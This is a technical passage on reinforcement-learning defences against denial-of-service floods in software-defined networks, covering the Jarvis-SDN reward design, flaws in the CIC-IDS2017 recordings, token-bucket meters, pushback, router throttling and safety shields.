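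When δ = 0.5, each byte contributes 1 − p to the reward, the probability that it is legitimate, so the total is the expected legitimate goodput. An operator who cares only about serving users could use this value. A higher δ also penalises attack traffic that gets through, even when no user suffers.

In the 8 Mbit/s example, even a low δ can protect users. If the score identifies the attacker perfectly and the controller respects the limit on total load, each megabit from the attacker adds 1 − 2δ to the reward, while each megabit from users adds 1.

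| What the controller does | δ = 0 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the whole flood, drops a third of user traffic | 8.0 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| Passes all user traffic, drops 20% of the flood | 7.8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Blocks the flood | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At δ = 0.4, the controller lets in most of the flood but no longer cuts users' traffic to make room for it. Any δ above about 0.08 prevents those cuts, because the reward only has to be slightly higher for users' bytes than for the attacker's. When the server is full, an imperfect score can therefore still protect users if it rates them as less suspicious than the attacker. Blocking a flood when there is spare capacity is harder, because the score p has to exceed a particular threshold.

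The fairness term F₂, as printed, makes complete blocking even harder, because its guaranteed minimum also covers attackers. With the same minimum of 0.5 Mbit/s and penalty of 10 as before, a controller facing traffic that is certain to be an attack would throttle it by 90% once δ passed 0.5. It would block the remaining 0.6 Mbit/s only once δ passed about 0.97.

#### Why the real threshold is different

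The real D covers more than one second, because a Q-value includes the reward expected later in the episode. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady benign flow that passes freely for a full minute is worth about 19 times the reward from its first second. Most of that value doesn't depend on the drop level the controller picks now, because the controller can pick a better one a second later.

The threshold therefore depends on how the designer scales D against F. Mudgerikar and colleagues describe the terms as normalised, but don't say how. Suppose they divided D by 19, so that its largest value for a flow matched the flow's throughput in one second. Dropping an attacker's packets now would then change D by only a nineteenth as much as it changes F, and a flow that was certain to be an attack would pass unless δ exceeded 0.95. An operator therefore can't rely on the simple formula to choose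 δ.

The second network also adds up D over the episode, although D already includes an estimate of the future. A flow's later behaviour can therefore influence a decision twice, once through the score and once through the controller's own planning. This might make the controller act earlier against a flow that looks likely to turn hostile, but it makes δ harder to interpret.

### The rate-control test

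Mudgerikar and colleagues compared δ values from 0 to 0.99 in Mininet, which emulates a network on one computer. Higher values stopped more attack traffic but served users less well. The researchers suggest values above 0.8 for risk-averse operators and below 0.2 for those more willing to take risks. By the one-step calculation, a controller at 0.2 would admit every attack, however strongly the score indicated one.

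Some of the harm to users comes from the scoring network itself. At the start of an episode, the counts don't yet show whether a flow is malicious, and the network throttles it until they do. It then blocks the flows that look like attacks and releases the others. Mudgerikar and colleagues call this desirable, and for a long download it probably is. But someone who opens a single web page may need only those first few seconds, and a TCP sender slows down further in response to lost packets.

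The plots show only averages, so 50% throttling could mean that the controller drops half of every flow or that it blocks half the flows and passes the rest. In the one-step calculation, the reward is proportional to the amount let through, so the best action is always to pass everything or block everything. If that also holds for the real controller, some new users would be cut off completely while others would be unaffected.

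#### Why an ordinary classifier's scores failed

Mudgerikar and colleagues also tried taking D from the deep neural network, whose final layer, called softmax, turns its output into a probability for each class. With these scores in the reward, the controller learned to take similar actions for malicious and benign flows, so the score gave almost no protection.

They explain that the classifier's scores don't take account of actions. A score depends only on the traffic, so it is the same whether the controller passes the flow or blocks it. Adding it to the reward therefore adds the same amount for every action. The score can still matter if an action changes the traffic, and so the score, in later seconds. In the current second, though, only F distinguishes one drop level from another, and F favours letting traffic through.

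The failure doesn't show that a classifier is unsuitable. When Mudgerikar and colleagues left out throughput and fairness and let each score determine the policy alone, the softmax version performed better than the Q-network. The obvious fix is to multiply the classifier's verdict by the bytes admitted, which gives D = (1 − a) b (1 − 2p). This score falls when the controller admits more of a likely attack, as in the one-step example. Mudgerikar and colleagues don't test this score, so we don't know whether the Q-network would outperform a classifier used this way.

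### Problems in the training recordings

The attack score can only be as good as the recordings it is based on. According to the official description, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, the recordings cover five days in July 2017, and the benign traffic imitates 25 users. The timetable lists about four and a half hours of the attacks that Jarvis-SDN used, so the 20,177 malicious episodes average 73 per minute of attack. Many of them must describe the same few minutes, and they vary much less than their number suggests.

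The only distributed flood in this data lasted 20 minutes and came from three machines. The network's firewall also translated their addresses into a single internal one, so at a switch behind it the traffic would have appeared to come from one sender. A controller trained on this data has no example of a flood in which hundreds of machines each send a small flow and the individual counts look ordinary.

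UDP floods, a common kind of attack, are missing too. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen) points out that every attack in the dataset except port scanning needs an established TCP connection, and Jarvis-SDN did not use the port scans. A UDP flood might stand out because the server sends so little back, but the scoring network was never trained on that pattern.

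Engelen and colleagues also found that the largest denial-of-service attack was ineffective. Hulk, the tool behind it, should make the server hold connections open, but this version asked the server to close them. Hulk accounts for 92% of the single-source denial-of-service flows in their corrected dataset, and Jarvis-SDN trained on Hulk traffic.

The labels are also a problem, because the dataset's creators marked traffic as an attack by its addresses and the time of day, without checking its content. When Engelen and colleagues excluded connections in which the attacker sent no data, one class of web attack shrank from 1,365 flows to 151, and SlowHTTPTest shrank from 5,109 to 1,742. Some of these connections are empty because the attack had already taken the server down, so it couldn't answer new requests. An operator fighting a flood might reasonably want to throttle those as well. The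 empty web attacks are harder to justify as training examples, because they teach a network to treat a failed connection as hostile.

Mudgerikar and colleagues worked from the raw packet recordings, so they avoided errors in the dataset's ready-made flow summaries. But *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports flaws in the packet capture as well as the labels, and a survey, *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), lists duplicated packets and incoherent timestamps among the problems users have reported. Both can distort packets and bytes per second, which are Jarvis-SDN's only inputs. Pekar and Jozsa removed duplicates and put packets back in order before using the same recordings. The Jarvis-SDN paper doesn't mention a comparable step.

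### Choosing δ

Mudgerikar and colleagues acknowledge that the right δ depends on the network and its users and is not trivial to find. They treat it as a setting to tune. Tuning it requires a way to tell which value worked best, but the paper gives only the two plots of drop levels and no measure that combines attack traffic stopped and user traffic lost.

In the one-step version, an operator could derive δ from the harm that hostile traffic does. If letting through a hostile byte does h times as much harm as serving a legitimate byte does good, the right weight is δ = (1 + h)/2. An h of 0.5 gives a δ of 0.75. But a fixed δ can't reflect changes in h. For example, a hostile request does more harm on a busy server than on an idle one. The request filter by Feng and colleagues handled this by changing its points as the server filled up.

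Researchers have met the same difficulty with other weighted penalties. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that penalty methods often need large or problem-specific weights, which can make the learned behaviour too cautious. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), the weight had to suit the relative sizes of the reward and the cost. When the researchers reduced the cost of an unsafe move, they needed a larger weight to get similar results. In Jarvis-SDN, the size of D depends on β, µ, the discount factor and the recorded traffic, so retraining the scoring network could change the effect of a δ the operator had already tuned.

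The attack score also depends on the share of attacks in the training data. About 14% of the episodes were malicious, far more than most networks would see on an ordinary day. Suppose training replayed all episodes equally often, and the model learned that a certain traffic pattern has a 62.5% chance of being an attack, which is the threshold at δ = 0.8. If only one episode in a thousand is malicious on the live network, the same pattern indicates an attack about 1% of the time. The controller would still throttle these flows, and nearly all of them would belong to real users. During a flood, when most traffic is hostile, the score can instead underestimate the chance of an attack.

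### Later work

Jarvis-SDN came out of a research programme that was looking for ways to secure networks shared by military allies. A summary from the programme describes the system as a "conceptual framework" with one implementation. Mudgerikar and colleagues had planned further experiments with other network conditions, routing and different learning algorithms. Mudgerikar's doctoral thesis, *Building the Intelligent IOT-EDGE*, applies the framework to routing as well as rate control.

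Other groups have continued to use Q-networks against floods in software-defined networks, with more emphasis on keeping service usable. Examples include ANR GRIFIN's QoSentry and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Scalable and QoS-Preserving DDoS Mitigation* (2026), a thesis on floods from poorly secured devices on 5G networks.

*Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the central controller's workload, which the Jarvis-SDN reward omits. For every new limit on a flow, the controller has to install a rule on a switch. If requests arrive faster than the controller can process them, a backlog builds up and defensive rules take effect late. For example, if a controller can handle 800 requests per second but has to update 1,000 flows every second, then after ten seconds 2,000 updates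 are waiting, and a new one takes two and a half seconds to reach the switch. A distributed flood could cause such a backlog just by adding flows, even if every flow's attack score were correct.

Their system includes a penalty for this load. A learning agent at each switch makes the fast decisions. At longer intervals, a group of language models reviews what happened and proposes changes to the reward's priorities and the safety thresholds. These changes take effect only if they pass a set of stress tests. In emulated attacks, the share of episodes with a catastrophic overload fell from 11.6% to 2.3% without retraining of the agents. An operator could revise δ in the same way, but the stress tests would still need a measure of how much user traffic is worth losing to stop an attack.

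## Fixed rate limits outside the learned controller

The remedies so far change what the controller learns, so they depend on labels, attack scores or weights being right. An operator can also place a fixed limit between the controller and the server, so traffic must pass both. If the controller admits 6 Mbit/s from a sender and the limit is 2 Mbit/s, the server receives 2 Mbit/s. Nothing the controller learns can raise the limit, even if its reward increases with every byte of a flood.

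A fixed rate limit restricts how much traffic an attacker can get through, but it can't make the controller serve anyone, so a controller that has learned to block a user can continue to do so. The restriction on the attacker is also no longer guaranteed if the controller can change the limit.

### How a token bucket works

Most rate limiters use a token bucket. Heinanen and Guerin (1999), in *A Single Rate Three Color Marker*, give exact rules for a version with two buckets. For a single bucket, they reduce to the following:

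1. The bucket holds at most B tokens, each worth one byte, and starts full.
2. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r. If the bucket is full, they are lost.
3. A packet may pass if the bucket holds at least as many tokens as the packet has bytes. The limiter then removes that many tokens.
4. If there are too few tokens, the packet is over the limit and the bucket keeps what it has.

The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* has an example that counts packets instead of bytes. The bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds, while a packet arrives every millisecond. The first packet leaves three tokens, and the next four leave 2⅓, 1⅔, 1 and ⅓. When the sixth packet arrives, the bucket has only ⅔ of a token, so the packet is over the limit. If the sender continues at this rate, one packet in three gets through.

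A sender can spend only the tokens in the bucket at the start plus those that have arrived since, so in t seconds it can send at most rt + B. This bound doesn't depend on when the sender transmits or on what the learned controller does.

Suppose the limiter in the 8 Mbit/s example allows 2 Mbit/s and has a bucket of 1 megabit. An attacker sending 6 Mbit/s uses tokens 4 Mbit/s faster than they arrive, so the bucket empties in a quarter of a second. The attacker gets 3 megabits through in the first second and 2 in each later one. During that quarter of a second, the server receives 9 Mbit/s, slightly more than it can take. A bucket of 0.1 megabits would shorten the overload to 25 milliseconds but also cut off more of the short bursts that ordinary programs send.

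The limiter can drop packets over the limit or hold them until enough tokens arrive. Holding them disrupts ordinary senders less but requires storage. A flood arriving at three times the permitted rate will fill any amount of storage, so dropping packets is the practical choice during an attack.

### Enforcing the limit in a switch

The Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.5.1* (2015) describes meters, which OpenFlow switches can use to enforce a rate limit. Entries in the flow table send their packets to a meter, which measures the combined rate of all the entries that use it. The switch drops packets above the target rate. Short bursts can still exceed the target because the measurement usually relies on a token bucket or a sliding window. Meters that drop packets are optional, so an operator has to check that the switch supports them.

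Meters can also work in layers. A switch could first limit each sender to 2 Mbit/s, then limit the combined traffic for the server to 8 Mbit/s.

An OpenFlow controller normally has the right to add, change and delete flow entries. A learned program with that right could remove the entry that sends traffic to the meter, and a throughput reward would encourage it to do so. The controller of Mudgerikar and colleagues can't do this because it only chooses among eleven drop fractions. A more flexible learner would need a separate program that controls the metering entries and rejects any rule that bypasses them.

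According to the Open Networking Foundation, a switch's packet count for a flow entry includes packets that the switch later drops. If the reward were based on that count, it would reward the controller for attack traffic that the meter had discarded. The meter would still protect the server, but the controller would learn to favour attack traffic in the decisions it still made. The operator can avoid this by basing the reward on traffic measured after the meter.

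### A cap of 2 Mbit/s per source

The simplest policy gives every source address the same cap. The table applies this cap to the server that can take 8 Mbit/s, with three users sending 1 Mbit/s each. It assumes the controller passes everything and that users don't slow down when they lose packets.

| Attack | Cap per source | Attack traffic delivered | User traffic delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
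| One source of 6 Mbit/s | None | 6 | 3 | 9 (overload) |
| One source of 6 Mbit/s | 2 Mbit/s | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Twenty sources of 1 Mbit/s | 2 Mbit/s | 20 | 3 | 23 (overload) |
| Twenty sources of 1 Mbit/s | 0.34 Mbit/s | 6.8 | About 1 | About 7.8 |

The cap works very well against one attacker. The attacker gets 2 Mbit/s, the users keep all 3 Mbit/s of their traffic, and the server still has spare capacity, so there is no longer any reason for the controller to cut the users' traffic. With a throughput reward, it would score highest by delivering all 5 Mbit/s.

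The cap does nothing against twenty sources sending 1 Mbit/s each, because every source is already below it. The server still receives almost three times what it can handle. Lowering the cap to 0.34 Mbit/s would prevent the overload, but users and attackers alike would lose about two thirds of their traffic.

To guarantee that the server never overloads, the number of sources multiplied by the cap must not exceed the server's capacity. With a capacity of 8 Mbit/s, four sources capped at 2 Mbit/s meet this condition exactly, and a fifth breaks it. A website with 1,000 visitors on the same server would have to cap each at 8 kbit/s, which is too slow to be useful. An operator would therefore set a higher cap and rely on visitors not all sending at once, but in a distributed flood many sources do send at once.

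Real botnets are far larger than twenty machines. Cloudflare (2025) estimated that Aisuru, a botnet behind many of the largest attacks that year, had infected between one and four million hosts. Its attacks peaked at 29.7 terabits per second. A million machines that each kept to the example's limit of 2 Mbit/s would still send 2 terabits per second, 250,000 times what the example server can take.

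A second meter, set to 8 Mbit/s for all the server's traffic, would stop the overload even then, but it would drop legitimate and attack packets alike. With twenty attacking sources, it would discard about 65% of all the traffic, and users' TCP connections would slow down further in response.

A cap can also waste capacity. In the single-attacker case, the server has 3 Mbit/s to spare, but a user who wanted to send 4 Mbit/s would get only 2 Mbit/s. An equal-share scheduler would give the spare capacity to users who want more.

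The location of the limiter matters too. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a site that limits each of its machines to 2 Mbit/s at the point where traffic enters the site. If an outside sender directs 8 Mbit/s of UDP traffic at one machine and never slows down, the limiter discards three quarters of it, but only after all of it has crossed the link into the site. When that link is the bottleneck, the limit has to be applied upstream of it.

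### Pushback

*Controlling High Bandwidth Aggregates in the Network* (Mahajan, Bellovin and colleagues, 2002) proposes a way to place limits upstream during an attack. The method limits an aggregate, a group of packets with something in common, such as a destination address. Packets from all twenty sources in the example would belong to one aggregate because they go to the same server.

When a router's queue has been losing an unusually large share of packets for several seconds, the router searches the dropped packets for destination addresses that appear much more often than average and groups neighbouring ones into aggregates. It then limits the largest aggregates just enough to bring the loss rate for other traffic down to a target. The limit must stay above the rate of the largest aggregate that the router leaves alone.

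Limiting the aggregate protects traffic to other destinations, but legitimate visitors to the attacked server share the limit with the attackers. Mahajan and colleagues therefore added pushback, in which the router sends its upstream neighbours a request to limit the aggregate before it arrives. Those neighbours can pass the request further upstream.

Suppose three links bring in 2, 5 and 12 Mbit/s of the aggregate, and the router limits the total to 10 Mbit/s. An equal split would be 3.3 Mbit/s each. The first link brings in only 2, so the remaining 8 is split equally between the other two, at 4 each. The first link loses no traffic, the second loses 20% and the third loses 67%. This is called max-min fairness, and it helps legitimate users if most of the attack arrives on the busiest link.

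In a simulation, Mahajan and colleagues compared four attackers sending 2 Mbit/s each with 32 sending 0.25 Mbit/s each, so both groups sent 8 Mbit/s when active. Pushback protected legitimate traffic to the attacked server in both cases, but that traffic's throughput was only about half as high with 32 attackers as with four. The simulated networks were deliberately simple, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real network. It makes sense that pushback worked less well against the 32 attackers, because fewer links carry mostly hostile traffic when an attack is more spread out.

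### Router Throttling

Yau, Lui and colleagues (2005), in *Defending Against Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks*, put the server in charge. The operator chooses a lower and an upper bound for the server's load. When the load exceeds the upper bound, the server asks a set of routers, typically several hops away, to limit the traffic they send it. Every router receives the same rate limit, or throttle, and the server keeps adjusting it:

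- Above the upper bound, it halves the throttle.
- Below the lower bound, it raises the throttle by a fixed step. If that barely changes the load, it removes the throttle.
- Between the bounds, it leaves the throttle alone.

Classic TCP adjusts its window in much the same way, and engineers call the pattern additive increase, multiplicative decrease.

Yau and colleagues work through an example with six routers in which the load should stay between 18 and 22 kilobits per second. Before any throttling, it is 59.9 kilobits per second.

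| Throttle at each router | Load on the server | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.78 | Halve it |
| 5 | 16.78 | Add 1 |
| 6 | 19.78 | Stop |

Three busy routers end up sending 6 each, while three quiet ones, which carry 0.22, 0.61 and 0.95, lose no traffic. The simpler version, in which every router forwards the same fraction of its traffic, reaches an acceptable load at 35%, but this cuts the quietest router from 0.22 to 0.08.

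For the 8 Mbit/s server, we can set load bounds of 6 and 8 Mbit/s and put each sender behind its own router. A throttle of 4 Mbit/s per router limits the single attacker to 4 Mbit/s and leaves the users' total of 3 Mbit/s unchanged. The load is then 7 Mbit/s, which is within the bounds, so the adjustment stops. The attacker gets twice as much as under the fixed cap of 2 Mbit/s, but no one has to choose a cap in advance.

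With twenty attackers, the server has to halve the throttle repeatedly. At 4, 2 and 1 Mbit/s, the load stays at 23 Mbit/s because no sender exceeds the throttle. At 0.5 the load falls to 11.5, and at 0.25 it falls to 5.75, which is slightly too low. Raising the throttle by 0.05 then brings the load to 6.9. The server is safe, but the users get only 0.9 of their 3 Mbit/s. In their tests, Yau and colleagues found that attackers who send no faster than users lose the same share of traffic as users, and that throttling is then mainly a way to keep the server running.

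Yau and colleagues found that a large step size could make the load oscillate, while a very small one made the system slow to respond. In the example, a step of 0.1 would raise the load from 5.75 to 8.05, forcing another halving before the system settled.

Throttling can help a lot when attackers send faster than users. In a simulated attack on a web server by 17 of 85 hosts, the server handled about 66% of the volume of legitimate clients' requests with throttling, compared with about 24% without it. Throttling at a distance from the server also protected users better than pushback in most tests. Near the server, traffic from many users has already merged, so a link full of legitimate visitors can look as busy as one carrying an attack.

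Malialis and Kudenko, whose agents learn their own drop rates, point out a weakness in this arrangement. The server has to keep sending instructions while it is under attack. A helper machine could send them instead, but Malialis and Kudenko note that it could become a target too.

### When a limit harms legitimate users

Every limit in this section can cause collateral damage by dropping legitimate traffic along with attack traffic. Pushback can make things worse for users close to an attacker. If its requests stop at a router that receives legitimate and attack traffic on the same link, those users suffer the same heavy losses as the attacker. Router Throttling also cuts off ordinary bursts that exceed the throttle, even when the network could have carried them.

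Per-source caps assume that an address identifies a sender, so an attacker can evade them by forging a different source address for each packet. Pushback and Router Throttling avoid this problem because they limit traffic according to its destination and the route it arrives on.

Reflection attacks are harder to separate from legitimate traffic by route. If the unwanted replies from innocent servers arrive evenly over all links, Mahajan and colleagues expect pushback to drop wanted and unwanted replies equally. Cloudflare reported a shift from botnet floods to reflection attacks in the first half of 2026.

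A sudden crowd of real visitors can also trigger a limit. Mahajan and colleagues simulated 32 sources visiting the same site while ten others sent requests elsewhere. Pushback cut the loss rate for the other traffic from 30% to 6% and raised the crowd's loss rate by only three percentage points, to 33%. The crowd's traffic was so much larger that reducing it slightly freed a lot of capacity.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that blocking traffic completely requires confidence that it is hostile, while a mild rate limit can be applied sooner because a mistake does less harm. This gives mild limits an advantage over a learned controller that switches between passing and blocking a flow based on an uncertain attack score.

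### Who sets the cap?

Someone has to decide how much traffic is too much, and usually has to do so beforehand, because most attacks are over within minutes.

The upper bound on a single server's load is mostly a technical question that its owner can answer by testing, but how to divide that load among senders is a matter of policy. Mahajan and colleagues argue that no neutral rule exists for aggregates, since nobody would want every destination to get an equal share of a congested link. They suggest that an internet provider could set the rule in its contracts, for example by promising a news site not to restrict its traffic unduly when many people visit at once.

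Limits that span several companies are harder to arrange. A provider that honours requests from other networks needs to know that they are genuine, because a false request would itself deny service. Yau and colleagues leave open the question of trust between networks. Floyd (2001) submitted the protocol for pushback requests as an IETF draft, *Pushback Messages for Controlling Aggregates in the Network*, but it expired without becoming a standard. An operator can avoid the problem by using only its own routers, but then it can't push the limits back beyond the edge of its network.

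### Limits tuned by learning

A large switch may carry too many flows to give each one a token bucket. It can instead use a heavy-hitter detector, an algorithm that looks for the largest flows using little memory, and apply buckets only to those. The detector's settings, such as how large a flow must be to count and how often to clear old counts, affect which flows it finds. Da Dalt and Perrig, in *Strategic Games and Zero Shot Attacks on Heavy-Hitter Network Flow Monitoring* (2026), tuned these settings with reinforcement learning. Their simulated switch carried up to 1,000 flows at a time and had only ten buckets.

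Each bucket's refill rate stayed fixed, but learning determined which flows got a bucket. A flow without one has no individual cap, so the guarantee rt + B no longer covers every sender.

The reward also affects which flows are worth limiting. For each flow it sends to a bucket, the detector loses one point per unit of traffic and gains two per unit the bucket drops. If a flow sends x and the cap is c, the long-run reward is 2(x − c) − x = x − 2c, so the detector gains only by limiting flows that send more than twice the cap. Concentrating on the largest flows is sensible with ten buckets, but an operator who wanted to enforce the cap strictly would need a larger reward for dropped traffic.

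In the simulation, a sender that adapted to the limiter was able to exceed the cap. Da Dalt and Perrig then hardened the limiter by training it jointly with such senders, using a method called Policy-Space Response Oracles:

1. Start with one trained policy for the sender and one for the limiter.
2. Test every sender policy against every limiter policy.
3. Calculate a Nash equilibrium, a choice of policies, or a random mixture of them, for each side such that neither could do better by changing its own choice alone.
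4. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's equilibrium choice.
5. Add both to the collection and repeat.

Keeping the old policies matters because a limiter trained only against the latest sender might become vulnerable again to an earlier one. Nine rounds produced ten policies for each side, and the final equilibrium consisted of a single policy for each.

Da Dalt and Perrig measured overuse as the data a sender delivered minus the data it lost. With a detector called ElasticSketch, joint training reduced overuse from 299% above the cap to 139%. With ALBUS, which was harder to exploit from the start, it fell from 85% to 64%. The ElasticSketch improvement may be slightly smaller than this, because the original sender scored a little better against the hardened detector than the jointly trained sender did, which works out at about 152% above the cap.

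Joint training therefore helped but didn't restore a strict limit, because the hardened ElasticSketch still let one sender get more than twice its allowance. These tests also used synthetic traffic, and a sender unlike any in the training collection might exceed its allowance by more.

Hardening also doesn't help against twenty modest sources, since none of them is a heavy flow. Da Dalt and Perrig note that a detector can group packets by destination instead, which would identify the attacked server as the heavy hitter. The switch could then limit the server's total traffic, but it would still need a rule for whose packets to drop. An operator can put an ordinary meter with a fixed total rate behind a learned limiter, so that the server stays within its capacity even when the limiter misses a flow.

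## Safety shields and constrained learning

A meter behind the controller can hold the server's total traffic to 8 Mbit/s, but it discards users' packets as well as the attacker's. A safety shield checks the controller's actions against a written rule and blocks those that could break it. It is more flexible than a meter because the rule can refer to anything the network measures. Constrained learning instead trains the controller to maximise throughput while keeping average harm below a stated bound. Both methods need a measurable definition of harm, which is difficult to write for a flood.

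### How a shield works

The use of shields in reinforcement learning goes back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017). They compute a shield in advance from two things:

- A *safety rule* states that something bad must never happen. They write it in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic.
- An *abstract model* of the environment lists what could happen after each action. It can be coarse, but it has to include everything that the real environment might do.

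One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve could add six litres in three seconds, so opening it at 94 might fill the tank by the time the valve could close again.

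This planning treats control as a game between the controller and its environment. At each step, the environment can make any move that the model allows, and the controller responds. A state is winning if the controller can obey the rule forever from there, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game in winning states. The tank's game had 602 states, and computing a shield for it took less than a second.

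A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, so an operator can add this kind of shield to a controller that is already trained. The designer can penalise the learner for the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Neither method guarantees that the learner will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

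### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation of the rule and interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model. In their tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and often learned faster.

The proof holds only while the environment behaves as the model assumes. If the environment does something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield stops excluding actions. Suppose an engineer assumes that no sender can exceed 10 Mbit/s, and an attacker sends at 60 Mbit/s. The shield would stop protecting the server just when the flood arrived. A safer design would switch to a strict fixed limit whenever the traffic contradicted the model.

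Later researchers have relaxed the need for a complete model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) deals with uncertain outcomes, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) deals with a learner that observes only part of the situation. Both methods still require some knowledge of the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that uses an approximate model built from the learner's own experience. This shield significantly reduced undesired events during training but did not eliminate them, partly because it has to allow actions that the learner has never tried. On a server, such a shield might be able to prevent overloads only after some had already happened.

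The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) still describes the method as ensuring provable safety. That is accurate as long as "safety" means obeying the written rule in an environment that matches the model.

### A load shield for the 8 Mbit/s server

The obvious rule for the example server is that the admitted load must never exceed 8 Mbit/s. If bᵢ is what sender i transmits and aᵢ is the fraction the controller drops, the rule is:

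always: Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ) bᵢ ≤ 8

The controller chooses each aᵢ before the next second's traffic arrives, so the model needs an upper bound on that traffic. Suppose each of the four senders has a 10 Mbit/s line. In the worst case, all four lines are full, and the rule holds only if the admitted fractions add up to 0.8 or less. The three users could then get at most 0.8 Mbit/s of their 3 Mbit/s through, even with no attack.

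Setting limits in megabits per second avoids this problem, because the shield then only has to check that the limits add up to no more than 8 megabits per second, whatever the senders do. The prototype by Mudgerikar and colleagues already converts drop fractions into bandwidth limits.

This shield barely restricts the controller. Suppose the attacker sends 6 Mbit/s, each of the three users sends 1 Mbit/s, and the controller sets each limit in steps of 10% of the sender's current rate. The shield excludes only 240 of the 14,641 (11⁴) possible combinations of limits. Of the rest, 81 deliver 8 Mbit/s, the highest possible throughput, and all of them cut users' traffic. In 66 of these, the whole flood passes and the users lose a third of their traffic. In the other 15, the attacker loses 10% of its traffic and the users lose 13%.

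The shield therefore permits the policy that passes the whole flood and harms users, because that policy obeys the rule and a shield that interferes as little as possible blocks only actions that would break it.

#### Who pays for the correction?

When the controller proposes an unsafe action, a post-posed shield replaces it. In the basic construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the replacement can be any safe action. They also describe a version in which the learner ranks actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. A controller that maximises throughput would give its top ranks to the 81 combinations described above, so its users would still lose traffic.

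Other designs replace an unsafe proposal with a similar safe one. *SafeSlice* (2025), which divides a mobile network's capacity among separate services, moves each unsafe allocation to the nearest safe one. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects simple violations by formula, for example by rescaling an allocation that exceeds the budget. If a more complicated violation remains, it reuses the most similar decision from a stored set of decisions known to be safe.

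The table shows several such corrections applied to a controller that proposes passing all 9 Mbit/s, assuming that the shield can set any rate and that users don't slow down.

| Correction | Attack traffic delivered | User traffic delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce every sender by the same percentage | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Nearest safe action, measured in Mbit/s | 5.75 | 2.25 |
| Nearest safe action, measured in drop fractions | 5.08 | 2.92 |
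| Cut the largest sender first | 5 | 3 |

All four deliver 8 Mbit/s and obey the rule. The two "nearest" actions differ because taking 0.25 Mbit/s from a sender is a small change in megabits but a quarter of a user's traffic. Cutting the largest sender first works best here, but if the 6 Mbit/s came from 60 machines sending 0.1 Mbit/s each, the users would be the largest senders and the whole cut would fall on them.

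### Rules that protect users

A more useful rule also has to specify whose traffic the controller may drop. For example, it could forbid dropping users' traffic while the users together send 8 Mbit/s or less. Combined with the load limit, this leaves only nine of the 14,641 combinations, all of which pass every user's traffic and cut the flood by between 20% and 100%. A controller rewarded for throughput would choose the 20% cut, which delivers 7.8 Mbit/s. The learned controller can then do little harm, but only because the rule leaves it little to decide.

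A designer could guarantee every sender a minimum rate to avoid having to identify users, but as with Jarvis-SDN's fairness term, a distributed flood can push the total guaranteed rate above the server's capacity. No action then satisfies both the guarantee and the capacity limit. Computing the shield would at least reveal this before deployment, because there would be no winning states.

The promise must also include a deadline or an amount to count as a safety rule, because no finite delay can prove that "every user eventually gets served" has been broken. "Every request gets an answer within five seconds" does count, though the shield needs enough capacity to keep it.

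#### Why "malicious" is hard to define

A shield can only apply rules to what it observes. If it receives only packet and byte counts, it can't distinguish a customer from a bot with identical counts. Malialis's "meek" attackers, for example, send at the same rate as ordinary users. More detailed measurements help, but Handley and Rescorla's argument still applies that a subtle attack can be hard to tell from a sudden crowd of real users.

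The rule could describe behaviour instead of intent, for example by requiring the controller to restrict any sender that loses half its packets for five seconds without slowing down. Temporal logic can express this rule. A constant-rate flood from one machine would trigger it, but so would many voice calls, which SPIFFY's similar test also misclassifies as attacks.

The rule can also use a detector's verdict, for example "never admit a flow that the detector marks as an attack". The proof then covers only the flows that the detector marks, which may not be the malicious ones. If the detector wrongly marks a customer, the shield blocks that customer every time. Unlike a rule based on a yes-or-no verdict, a reward that uses the probability of an attack can account for uncertainty.

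### Learning the rule by observation: Jarvis

Instead of writing the rule, designers can have the system infer it from normal behaviour. Jarvis-SDN grew out of *Jarvis* (Mudgerikar and Bertino, 2020), which did this for smart homes so that it could save energy and control temperature without unsafe actions.

Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how Jarvis learns which actions to allow. During a learning phase, the user performs or approves actions, and the system records which action follows each combination of device states. A neural network, trained on user-labelled examples, filters out harmless malfunctions and mistakes. Jarvis then allows the transitions that occurred more often than a set threshold and gives all others a probability of zero. The reinforcement learner explores only the allowed transitions, so the table of these transitions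 acts much like a preemptive shield. Its guarantee is weaker than a shield's because Jarvis treats familiar behaviour as safe without proving anything about the consequences.

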